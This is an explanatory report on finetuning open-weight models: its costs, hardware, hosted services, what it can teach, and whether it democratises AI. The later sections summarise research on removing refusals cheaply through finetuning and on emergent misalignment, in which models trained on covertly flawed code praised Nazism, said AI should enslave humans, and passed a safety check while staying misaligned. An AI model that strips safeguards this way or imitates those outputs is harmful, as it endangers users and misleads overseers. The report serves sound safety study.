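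Both companies measured prediction error, which is an imperfect guide to quality. O'Neill and colleagues found that it ranked finetuned models well when the base model, dataset and method stayed the same, but not across model families. A method that achieves 98% of the improvement in prediction may therefore not achieve 98% of the improvement in useful work. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also notes that a standard measure derived from prediction error cannot distinguish a model that has learned new facts from one that has picked up a new style.

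### Teaching a model new facts

Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, directly tested how well models learn new facts. They took map data from 14 small cities and replaced every name with a code so that the model could not already know the answers. They trained a 4B model on 1,938 questions, such as which road is nearest to a given place, then tested it on 900 reworded questions about the same facts. Before training, it got about 10% right, roughly what guessing would achieve. The table shows each method at the point in training when it came closest to 95% accuracy, averaged over five runs.

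| Method | Reworded questions correct | Share of general ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

QLoRA could teach the model new facts, and at the higher ranks it taught more of them than full finetuning did. But learning them made the model worse at coding, reasoning and following instructions. At rank 64, the setting used for Guanaco, it lost most of these abilities. A smaller model trained with ordinary LoRA showed the same trade-off, so compression is probably not the cause. QLoRA and full finetuning also used different training settings, which may explain part of the difference between them.

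When the same team trained the 4B model on 94,000 worked maths problems, the trade-off almost disappeared. Full finetuning averaged 42.5% on six maths tests and rank-16 QLoRA averaged 42.6%, and the model's general ability fell by only about two points with either method. The team's explanation is that the model had already learned much of the mathematics in pretraining, whereas the coded map facts were entirely new to it.

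### Reinforcement learning with small adapters

In all the experiments described so far, the model learned by copying example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers now widely use this method to improve reasoning. Dettmers and colleagues did not use it, but it suits small adapters.

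Thinking Machines Lab argues that a small adapter is enough because each attempt at a problem shows only whether the answer was right, which is about one bit of information. One of its runs used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on an 8B model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that much information. In the lab's tests, rank-1 adapters performed as well as full finetuning.

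In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. When they trained the same 13 numbers on example solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83%. They estimate that learning from examples needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to get the same result. Thirteen numbers are too few to store much mathematical knowledge, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

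Other teams have had less success with plain LoRA. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, raised a 1.5B model's average on maths tests from 40.5% to 42.5% with LoRA and to 44.9% with full finetuning. DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of weight changes separately, reached 46.6%. They also found rank 1 too small, contrary to Thinking Machines Lab. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, tested an 8B Qwen model and found the two methods about equal on hard maths, where LoRA scored 78.1% and full finetuning 77.3%. On logic puzzles, however, LoRA scored 11.8% and full finetuning 19.1%. On maths, LoRA worked at rank 1 but fell to 4.7% at rank 128, a collapse that Thinking Machines Lab had not seen with the same model.

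Some of this disagreement is probably chance. Kazakov and Javat's full finetuning results on hard maths had a spread of more than seven points over three runs, and they ran the puzzle comparison only once. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites simulations in which comparisons with one run per method missed three out of four real improvements and reported a false one about a tenth of the time. Differences in training settings also matter, so LoRA can match full finetuning here, but not reliably.

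Reinforcement learning is nevertheless possible on a small budget. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes runs within 48 GB of memory, which was too little for full finetuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a project called Tina that substantially improved a 1.5B model's reasoning for about $9. *Tina* (2025) builds on the idea that LoRA mainly teaches a model the format of reasoning and leaves its knowledge unchanged.

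### Changing behaviour and adding ability

Tone and format need the least training. The untuned LLaMA answered with a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, it did so in 50%, and the share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99%. Finetuning changes willingness to answer in a similar way. Gudibande and colleagues' models learned to decline questionable requests by imitating ChatGPT, without separate safety training. Finetuning can also remove such refusals, as a later section describes.

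Skills such as mathematical reasoning can also improve with little training, if the base model already has some basis for them. Kazakov and Javat gave three 8B models the same kind of reinforcement learning on hard maths. Qwen reached 79% with its best LoRA adapter, while Llama 3.1 and Apertus stayed below 3%. Qwen's developers had pretrained it on more than twice as much text, which may explain the gap, although the models also differ in other ways. No adapter the researchers tried made up for the weaker starting point of Llama and Apertus.

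Teaching a model new knowledge takes more work. Someone has to collect examples of each fact, and a model that absorbs many of them may lose other abilities. Teaching it a whole new field takes far more data, so time as well as memory limits what a single GPU can do. At the speed of Meta's pretraining run for the 7B LLaMA, one data-centre GPU would take about ten weeks to process the 20 billion tokens of code in Biderman and colleagues' experiment, and a model trained with LoRA would still learn less from them than one trained with full finetuning. People with a single GPU can therefore change how a model behaves much more easily than they can make it an expert in something new. For broad gains in ability, they depend mostly on someone else releasing a better base model. A later section covers whether narrow finetuning can still add dangerous skills.

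## Who can finetune which models now, and what do they use it for?

In late 2026, a single consumer GPU can finetune a model of about 30 to 40 billion parameters, not much larger than was possible with QLoRA in 2023. The best open-weight models are now more than ten times the size of the largest LLaMA, and their weights no longer fit on one card, even at 4-bit precision. Anyone who wants to finetune one can now pay a company to run the training, often for a few hundred dollars.

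### What one GPU can train

Unsloth, which makes finetuning software, publishes the minimum GPU memory its software needs for each model size. The table below uses those minimums to show the largest listed model size that fits on each of several common cards, first with QLoRA and then with ordinary LoRA on a 16-bit base model.

| Card | Memory | With QLoRA | With 16-bit LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range consumer (Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti) | 16 GB | 14B (8.5 GB) | 3B (8 GB) |
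| Top consumer card of 2023 | 24 GB | 27B (22 GB) | 9B (24 GB) |
| Top consumer card now (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 40B (30 GB) | 11B (29 GB) |
| Professional workstation | 48 GB | 81B (48 GB) | 14B (33 GB) |
| Data centre (Nvidia A100) | 80 GB | 90B (53 GB) | 32B (76 GB) |

The list has gaps, so some cards could train a model sized between two entries. Unsloth warns that these memory figures are absolute minimums and that some models need more. An 81B model, for instance, leaves no spare memory on a 48 GB card. Storing models in 4-bit form still makes a large difference, as the two right-hand columns show. Without it, the best consumer card can train a model of only about 11B.

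Unsloth's software also runs on AMD and Intel GPUs, on Macs, and on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. The DGX Spark's processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the 4-bit weights of a model with well over 100 billion parameters, but this memory is slower than a graphics card's.

Buying a card has become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) found that the lowest US price had reached $4,288, and that the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti had gone from $429 to $569. The Next Web reported that card makers blamed a shortage of memory chips. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which covered the last quarter of the year, found that prices then rose 35% in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* later reported that the cheapest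 air-cooled RTX 5090s cost at least three times the official price, or about $6,000.

Renting is cheap by comparison. In August 2024 Marie (2024), in *Multi-GPU Fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 70B with FSDP and QLoRA*, finetuned a 70B model on two 24 GB cards that cost $0.66 an hour for the pair. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, an article on the blog of the cloud company Beam, gives Beam's July 2026 price for an 80 GB A100 as $1.30 an hour. At that rate, $6,000 pays for about 4,600 hours, or more than six months of continuous use, on a card with two and a half times the memory of an RTX 5090. Buying a card to finetune models therefore makes sense mainly for people who train constantly or cannot send their data off-site, though many others already own one for games.

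### The leading open models have outgrown it

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which tied with Kimi K3, another Chinese model, for the highest score among open-weight models on a widely cited index of benchmarks. It scored 60 points, against 63 for the best closed model in the same comparison, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Z.ai says the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion.

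The table gives the memory for the weights alone, at half a byte each.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB cards needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical 30B model | 30B | 15 GB | 1 |
| Largest LLaMA (2023) | 65B | 33 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 160 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B | 377 GB | 5 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2,800B | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Even GLM-5.3-Flash would completely fill two data-centre cards, and training it would require at least one more card to hold the adapters, quantization constants and intermediate results. Between 2023 and 2026, the memory of the largest consumer card grew by a third, from 24 GB to 32 GB, while the size of a leading open model grew more than elevenfold.

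These large models use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for any one token. This saves a lot of computation but not much GPU memory, because the next token may need a different 18 billion. Marie judged that keeping part of a model in the computer's main memory, when it is too big for one consumer card, would make training extremely slow, even with a high-end processor.

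When Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, hobbyists on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models, objected to the name. An earlier Z.ai "Flash" model had 30 billion parameters and ran on home hardware. One user complained that the new one was ten times bigger and impossible to run locally.

### Paying someone else to run the training

Hosted finetuning offers a way around the memory limit. One of the best-documented services is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, whose research on LoRA the previous section described. Tinker launched in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December. Normally, training across many GPUs requires adapting the code to run on all of them, which takes highly specialised skills (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A Tinker customer instead writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer with no GPU. The program sends examples to Thinking Machines, whose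 servers calculate the gradients and update the weights. The customer chooses the data, controls the training procedure and can download the trained weights.

Tinker offers only LoRA, which keeps costs down. Huynh explains that one copy of the base model in GPU memory can serve many customers at once, because each of them trains only a small adapter. The company behind Tinker therefore has a commercial interest in its finding that LoRA usually matches full finetuning, although Baseten's larger comparison reached a similar result.

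Customers pay by the token. The table shows the cost of training on 50 million tokens, based on the autumn 2026 training prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. Huynh equates that many tokens to 10,000 to 15,000 examples repeated a few times.

| Base model | Parameters, total | Parameters used per token | Price per million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 8B | $0.44 | $22 |
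| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | $4.10 | $205 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 18B | $5.58 | $279 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B | 40B | $14.58 | $729 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2,800B | 104B | $32.00 | $1,600 |

GLM-5.3-Flash costs only about a third more to train than a model one twelfth its size, because the price depends mostly on how many parameters each token uses. One pass through Guanaco's 9,000 training conversations, at a high estimate of 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $130 on GLM-5.3. Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to generate many attempts and Tinker also charges for generated tokens. Alibaba Cloud lists training on its own Qwen3-32B at the equivalent of $8 per million tokens, more than Tinker charges for GLM-5.3-Flash.

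For a model that fits on one card, renting the card is still cheaper. Huynh estimates that training an 8B model on 50 million tokens costs under $5 on a rented A100, compared with $22 on Tinker. This is a competitor's estimate, and it assumes that the card is always busy. Huynh estimates that paying by the token usually costs less if the card is busy less than about 40% to 50% of the time, and concedes that Tinker is the better choice for very large models.

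The customer gives up some control in return. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company can add or remove models "at any time in its sole discretion". It can also change its prices, review what customers do and suspend their accounts, but it promises not to train its own models on their data. On 12 June 2026 the company retired 19 models, including every version of Meta's Llama on the service, and customers could no longer train or run them there. In July it raised training prices by about 10% and prices for generated text by about 50%. According to Huynh, the company attributed the increases to the rising cost of computing. Customers who had downloaded their finished weights could keep using them elsewhere, but would have had to rewrite their training programs to continue training.

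None of this applies to a person who finetunes a small enough model on their own GPU. People can therefore adapt small models privately and without permission, but most can adapt the largest models only through a hosted finetuning company that knows who they are. Renting several GPUs is a middle option that lets customers choose the model and method but requires the skills that Tinker makes unnecessary.

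### Data, expertise and evaluation

Finetuning also requires training examples, which can cost more than the computing. Stanford's Alpaca team spent up to five times as much on generating examples as on training. Nvidia advises that 100 to 1,000 examples are enough for LoRA or QLoRA, and one person could write that many in a few weeks. That may be enough to change a model's tone or format, but more ambitious projects need far more examples or expert work. Mantic, a forecasting company, used about 10,000 questions whose answers had since become known. Mercor, which builds training tasks for AI companies, used 1,240 tasks in banking, law and consulting, each with marking criteria written by experts. For a project like Mercor's, a small organisation could afford the GPU time much more easily than it could afford to pay the experts.

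Tinker manages the GPUs for its customers, but Thinking Machines says it is not a "magic black box" that makes finetuning easy. Customers still have to choose the learning rate and the adapter's rank, decide what counts as a good answer, and notice when training goes wrong. Mistakes on small models are cheap. Huynh cites a tutorial in which someone finetuned an 8B model on 7,244 examples for about $25, including the failed runs.

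Evaluation may be the hardest of the three to do without. A finetuned model can sound better while becoming less accurate, as the imitation models did, and the only way to find out is to test it on questions that were not in its training data. Thinking Machines offers no warranty on the models its customers make. A bank can check a finetuned model against its analysts' past decisions, but a volunteer group adapting a model to a language with few written tests may have to rely on speakers of that language to check it.

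### What people have built

An early use of finetuning was adapting models to minority languages that large companies neglect. Chan and colleagues observed in 2023 that accessible finetuning had already let people do this, and doubted that one central developer could realistically provide a version for each of several hundred languages. They did not report how many languages had gained a model or how well the models worked.

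Thinking Machines' *Tinker* gives more specific results from 15 projects that used the service. The company picked the projects and customers supplied most of the numbers, so the results show what is possible rather than typical.

The investment firm Bridgewater trained a version of Qwen3-235B to pick out financial news and analysis that mattered to its investors. On six such tasks, the model was right 84.7% of the time, against 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Exa, a search company, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web. Training raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 83.9%. A model almost sixty times its size, with the same search tools but without this training, scored 77.4%. Results like this explain why the single GPU still matters, since someone who needs a model for one narrow job may not need the largest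 one.

In medicine, Lightning Rod Labs trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to predict events during a hospital stay, such as whether a patient would need dialysis, from earlier notes. On 500 questions, its prediction error was 27% lower than the base model's and about the same as that of OpenAI's closed GPT-5. Thinking Machines says this test on past cases does not show how the model would perform in a clinic.

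Dettmers and colleagues hoped that finetuning at home would protect privacy. With a hosted service, the data goes to the provider's computers. Huynh, again writing for a competitor, noted in July 2026 that Tinker had no public security audit of the kind many regulated businesses ask for. A hospital that wants to keep its records in-house can still finetune on its own hardware. By the arithmetic above, the 4-bit weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, take up about 59 GB and would fit on one 80 GB data-centre card.

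Academic researchers use cheap finetuning to study models as well as to improve them. Chan and colleagues cite the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. Researchers discovered it by finetuning models on new facts and testing them in both directions. A Stanford team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write out its reasoning in a way that makes it easier to tell what influenced its answers. Monitoring accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 test questions, although the team ran the experiment only once. To reduce forgetting, MIT researchers had a 7B model learn from its own responses, guided by expert demonstrations. It scored 70.6% on a test of using software tools, compared with 63.2% after ordinary finetuning. It also kept nearly all of its earlier abilities, while the ordinarily finetuned model lost about nine points. Researchers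 can do this kind of work without the budget of a large AI company if they have access to a model's weights or a finetuning service.

Fourteen of the 15 projects name their base model. Half of those 14 used a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which a consumer card has enough memory to finetune with QLoRA. Three used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights fit on one data-centre card, and four used models that need several cards. The seven projects with the smallest models presumably paid to use a service built for huge models for its speed and convenience, since reinforcement learning on one card can take a very long time.

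Six of the 14 started from Chinese models, six from OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and two from Nvidia's Nemotron. Chinese models are also spreading among American companies more generally, according to a November 2026 report by two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report says that startups and large firms choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, and it names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. A company can use a model without finetuning it, so these examples do not show how many companies have made their own derivatives. The chairmen consider the trend a security risk, and a later section discusses their proposals.

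### Is this democratisation?

Supporters of cheap finetuning often call it democratic. PyTorch's guide to QLoRA, for instance, credits it with contributing to the "democratization of AI". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) pointed out that people use the word for at least four goals: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits and other benefits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. Chan and colleagues, summarising this work, concluded that downloadable weights mostly help with use and development.

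The evidence since 2023 is strongest for development. In early 2023, finetuning a 65B model took at least two servers. Now a student with a few hundred dollars can adapt a model that comes close to the best closed models on benchmarks, though the result is still a derivative of someone else's model. Developers have already finetuned almost all the models on Tinker's list. The only two raw pretrained models, which give the most freedom to shape behaviour from the start, both come from Alibaba.

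Wider use of AI is harder to attribute to finetuning. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model in a local language removes one obstacle for people there, but they still need a device and an internet connection.

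So far, the clearest profits have gone to businesses that replace an expensive closed model with a cheap finetuned one, as Bridgewater did, and to companies that sell or rent out GPUs. Customers also gain if competition lowers prices, but finetuning itself does nothing to spread the gains further.

The word "democratization" fits governance least well. Anyone with the weights can decide how their own copy behaves, which gives them real power over their own tools. But they have no say in what data the developer uses for the next model, or whether it releases that model at all. Private control can also work against collective decisions, since a rule that most people support will not bind someone running a private copy.

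Widder and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open (For Business)* that openness alone does not democratise AI, because a handful of companies control the computing power, data and labour needed to build large models. Those companies also benefit when outsiders improve open tools for free. On this view, people who finetune can adapt a model but still depend on the companies that build it.

Events in 2026 support much of this. All the models on Tinker's list come from seven companies, three American and four Chinese. When Z.ai made its new "Flash" model ten times larger than the old one, hobbyists complained but could do little else. Some suppliers also depend on other suppliers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines pretrained its own open model, Inkling, as a base for customisation, but used data generated by other open models, including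 the Chinese Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also attaches conditions to the weights the company releases, which apply to anyone who downloads them and to modified versions.

The counterargument is that people who finetune models depend less on developers than tenants do on landlords. A developer can stop releasing models but cannot take back those that people have already downloaded. Users can also change supplier. On Tinker, switching to another base model means changing one line of code, though the customer must then train a new adapter because one made for the old model won't work. There are also more suppliers than in early 2023, when the strongest open model came from one company and reached the public through a leak. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed Inkling as another American option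 besides Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4, alongside the Chinese models. Chan and colleagues worried about misuse but thought that broad access could help prevent a dangerous gap in power between those who control the best models and everyone else. For example, civic groups could finetune their own models to check facts in the media.

With seven suppliers, no single company can cut everybody off. But users still have no influence over what the next base model can do, and they are protected only while some of the seven find it worthwhile to give their weights away. Large companies may also have an advantage in finetuning, as well as in pretraining. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 purely by finetuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and gained seven points on the benchmark index. GLM-5.2's licence allowed anyone to try the same, but the training needed more simulated workspaces than Z.ai's own developers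 could build, so Z.ai had AI agents build them.

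## How easily does finetuning undo a model's safety training?

In 2023, researchers got a closed OpenAI model to answer most of the harmful requests in their test by finetuning it on ten examples through a hosted service, for less than 20 cents. Another team got similar results with a 70B open-weight model on one GPU for under $200, and by 2024 the GPU time needed to do this to a model of that size cost less than $2.50. Finetuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, though the size of the effect varies widely.

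### Removing refusals on purpose

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested two models with extensive safety training. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers finetune through its interface. The other was the 7B chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had released with open weights. The team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5. They called the share of answers rated 5 the harmfulness rate.

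Before finetuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 1.8% of the test requests. Finetuning on ten harmful examples raised this to 88.8%, and using a hundred raised it only a little further, to 91.8%. Llama 2 went from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred. None of the test requests appeared in the finetuning examples, so the models had become more likely to answer harmful requests in general. Their developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train them to refuse such requests.

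OpenAI screened its customers' training data, but its checks did not stop these runs. Better screening could have caught them, since a checker based on GPT-4 flagged all 100 harmful examples. But the team found that ten examples with no openly harmful content could have a similar effect, and no checker they tried flagged those. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) finetuned the largest Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used LoRA on a compressed copy of the model, much as QLoRA does. Their budget of under $200 covered both the GPU and the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the finetuned one refused five (0.6%).

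The finetuning did not reduce general ability. The 70B model's score rose from 62% to 63% on the MMLU exam and from 82% to 83% on a common-sense test. Lermen and colleagues withheld the finetuned weights, the training data and the exact method to make misuse harder.

Removing safety training soon became faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the GPU time needed at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the 70B version of Llama 3, removal took 45 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $2.50. This excludes the cost of preparing examples, which the earlier $200 included, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But both are small compared with what a developer spends on safety training.

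Newer models have the same problem. In February 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* that finetuning safety had not improved along with capabilities, even in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for finetuning. Some developers have tried to make open-weight models resist tampering, but the UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes these attempts as easy to undo. A later section covers them.

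### What the scores measure

All these figures measure willingness to answer. GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the usage policies, not whether its advice would work. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, and a person then read the 70B model's answers to catch any the search had missed. This method counts a confident answer full of mistakes the same as an expert one.

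The exam scores show that the finetuned 70B model was about as capable as before, which in 2023 meant getting more than a third of MMLU's questions wrong. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of the time had limited scope for misuse, and based their warning on what later models might be able to do. The harm that a model can do once it will answer anything is limited by its knowledge and abilities, which the next section discusses.

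### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also finetuned the same two models on ordinary public datasets, as a company might when building a product. They used the Stanford team's Alpaca data, a similar collection called Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
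| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The increases are much smaller than in the deliberate case, but nobody intended them. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others. The team gave the example of a school that adapts a model into a tutor for teenagers. The school might trust the developer's safety training and never test whether it survived finetuning.

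How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the finetuning method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) finetuned each of two newer models on harmless Alpaca examples, once with full finetuning and once with LoRA, and then tested them on harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows the share of these requests that each model answered unsafely.

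| Model | Before | 100 examples, full finetuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full finetuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Finetuning with LoRA on a hundred examples did not weaken the models' safety training. This fits the earlier finding that LoRA models lose less of what they had learned before. With 5,000 examples, LoRA preserved less of the safety training, and the drop was much larger for Llama than for Qwen, but both models still answered fewer harmful requests than after full finetuning.

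The results for full finetuning may overstate the usual risk, because the training also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's MMLU score fell from 69% to 55% after the first hundred examples and to 28% after 5,000, which is barely better than guessing and would leave the model of little use. Qwen is more worrying because it answered most of the harmful requests after a hundred examples while losing less than five points on MMLU.

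LoRA is not always safer than full finetuning. In tests on models that handle both images and text, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LoRA weakened safety more than full finetuning on the same data. That data included some harmful examples, and when the researchers removed them, the two methods had about the same effect on safety. LoRA seems to preserve refusals when the data is clean but pick up bad behaviour quickly from a few bad examples.

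Laboratory runs like these don't show what happens to the models people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared a sample of public models from Hugging Face with Meta and Alibaba's safety-trained releases, scoring each model from 0 to 100 on several sets of harmful requests. Eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B averaged 4.9 points lower than Meta's version. Four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B showed no drop on average.

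Even the Llama figure is probably a little high as an estimate of accidental damage. One of the eight models is Meta's raw pretrained model, which never had safety training, and excluding it lowers the average loss to about 3.1 points. The sample also includes variants that people made unsafe on purpose. But the score may miss some changes, since a variant built never to refuse requests lost only 1.9 points. The researchers chose well-documented models, so the sample does not represent everything on the site.

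General ability fell by about nine points in both families, more than safety did. Some derivatives became too cautious instead. One Qwen derivative gained 18 points on safety but did 30 points worse at answering harmless requests that sound risky. Harmless finetuning can destroy a model's refusals in an experiment, but many published derivatives of small models keep most of them, so only testing can show whether a particular derivative still refuses harmful requests.

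### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* an effect they first reported in February 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, for instance, it sometimes proposed something cruel. Other answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

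The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight open-ended questions, the finetuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The newer GPT-4.1, when finetuned, gave them about 50% of the time, and weaker models rarely did. The researchers selected the questions for this test, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. They also caution that their tests may not predict practical harm.

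The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for flaws, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. A model that learns to slip flaws into a trusting user's code may be learning to act like someone who wants to harm the user. In support, they cite other researchers' finding that such training strengthens a "toxic persona" pattern in a model's internal activity.

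Emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusals. The models trained on flawed code still refused most openly harmful requests, and models finetuned to stop refusing did not show the same broadly malicious behavior. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a pretrained model that had not been safety-trained, so the loss of safety training cannot fully explain it.

Emergent misalignment does not require full finetuning. Researchers have produced it with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in Qwen models of 235B and 397B parameters after LoRA training on Tinker. The same study also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 finetuned through OpenAI's interface. The effect is broad, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as uneven across questions.

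A company that finetunes a model seems less likely to make it misaligned by accident than to remove some of its refusals. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite, at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared. Most of the datasets that have caused it were at least partly AI-generated. Models trained on incorrect answers written by people also became misaligned, but they tended to become incoherent too, which a user would probably notice.

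Repairs to an affected model are harder to verify, because the model can pass the standard test and still be misaligned in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a misaligned GPT-4o passed that test almost perfectly after being finetuned on a further 10,000 examples of good behaviour. But when its instructions resembled the original coding task, it still occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

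### Why safety training is so fragile

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with an apology will almost always continue as a refusal. A model can therefore learn to refuse just by learning to open with an apology.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a team that included some of the researchers behind the 2023 study, found several signs that this is what happens:

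- The 7B Llama 2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its replies to harmful requests.
- The raw pretrained version, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to as low as 2%.
- The safety-trained and raw models differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Further into the answer, their predictions were much more alike.
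- Once a reply had already started out harmful, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

Finetuning on harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer. After a few weight updates, the share of the chat model's answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 88%. Such a small change is enough because the model could already write the rest of a harmful answer.

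Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write sample refusals refuse from the first word, and would find it unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then stop. When training uses ratings of the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would be rated badly.

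Guo and colleagues found compatible evidence inside the network. After harmless finetuning, signs of a coming refusal still grew stronger from layer to layer when the model processed a harmful request, but signs of compliance grew faster and became stronger. A few examples of refusals reversed the damage. Ten brought the share of harmful responses back to zero in models that had stopped refusing after finetuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after finetuning on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly teach a model which requests are harmful, so it must have kept the ability to recognize them.

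Starting the reply with an apology cut unsafe answers from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama 3.1, but only from 86% to 35% in another that had received less safety training. The opening words are therefore a large part of the explanation, but not all of it.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes another theory, "elasticity", in which a disturbed model moves back towards its pretraining and larger datasets pull it more strongly. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so almost any disturbance would favour the behaviour learned in pretraining. This theory of why safety training gives way is compatible with the first explanation, which covers where in a reply safety training acts.

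Both of these close studies used models of 7B or 8B parameters, and Guo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the largest models work the same way. The deliberate removals of safety training at 70B and in closed models are at least consistent with the same mechanism. The unchanged exam scores of Lermen and colleagues' model are also consistent with it, since finetuning that only reopens access to existing knowledge should not affect the model's other abilities.

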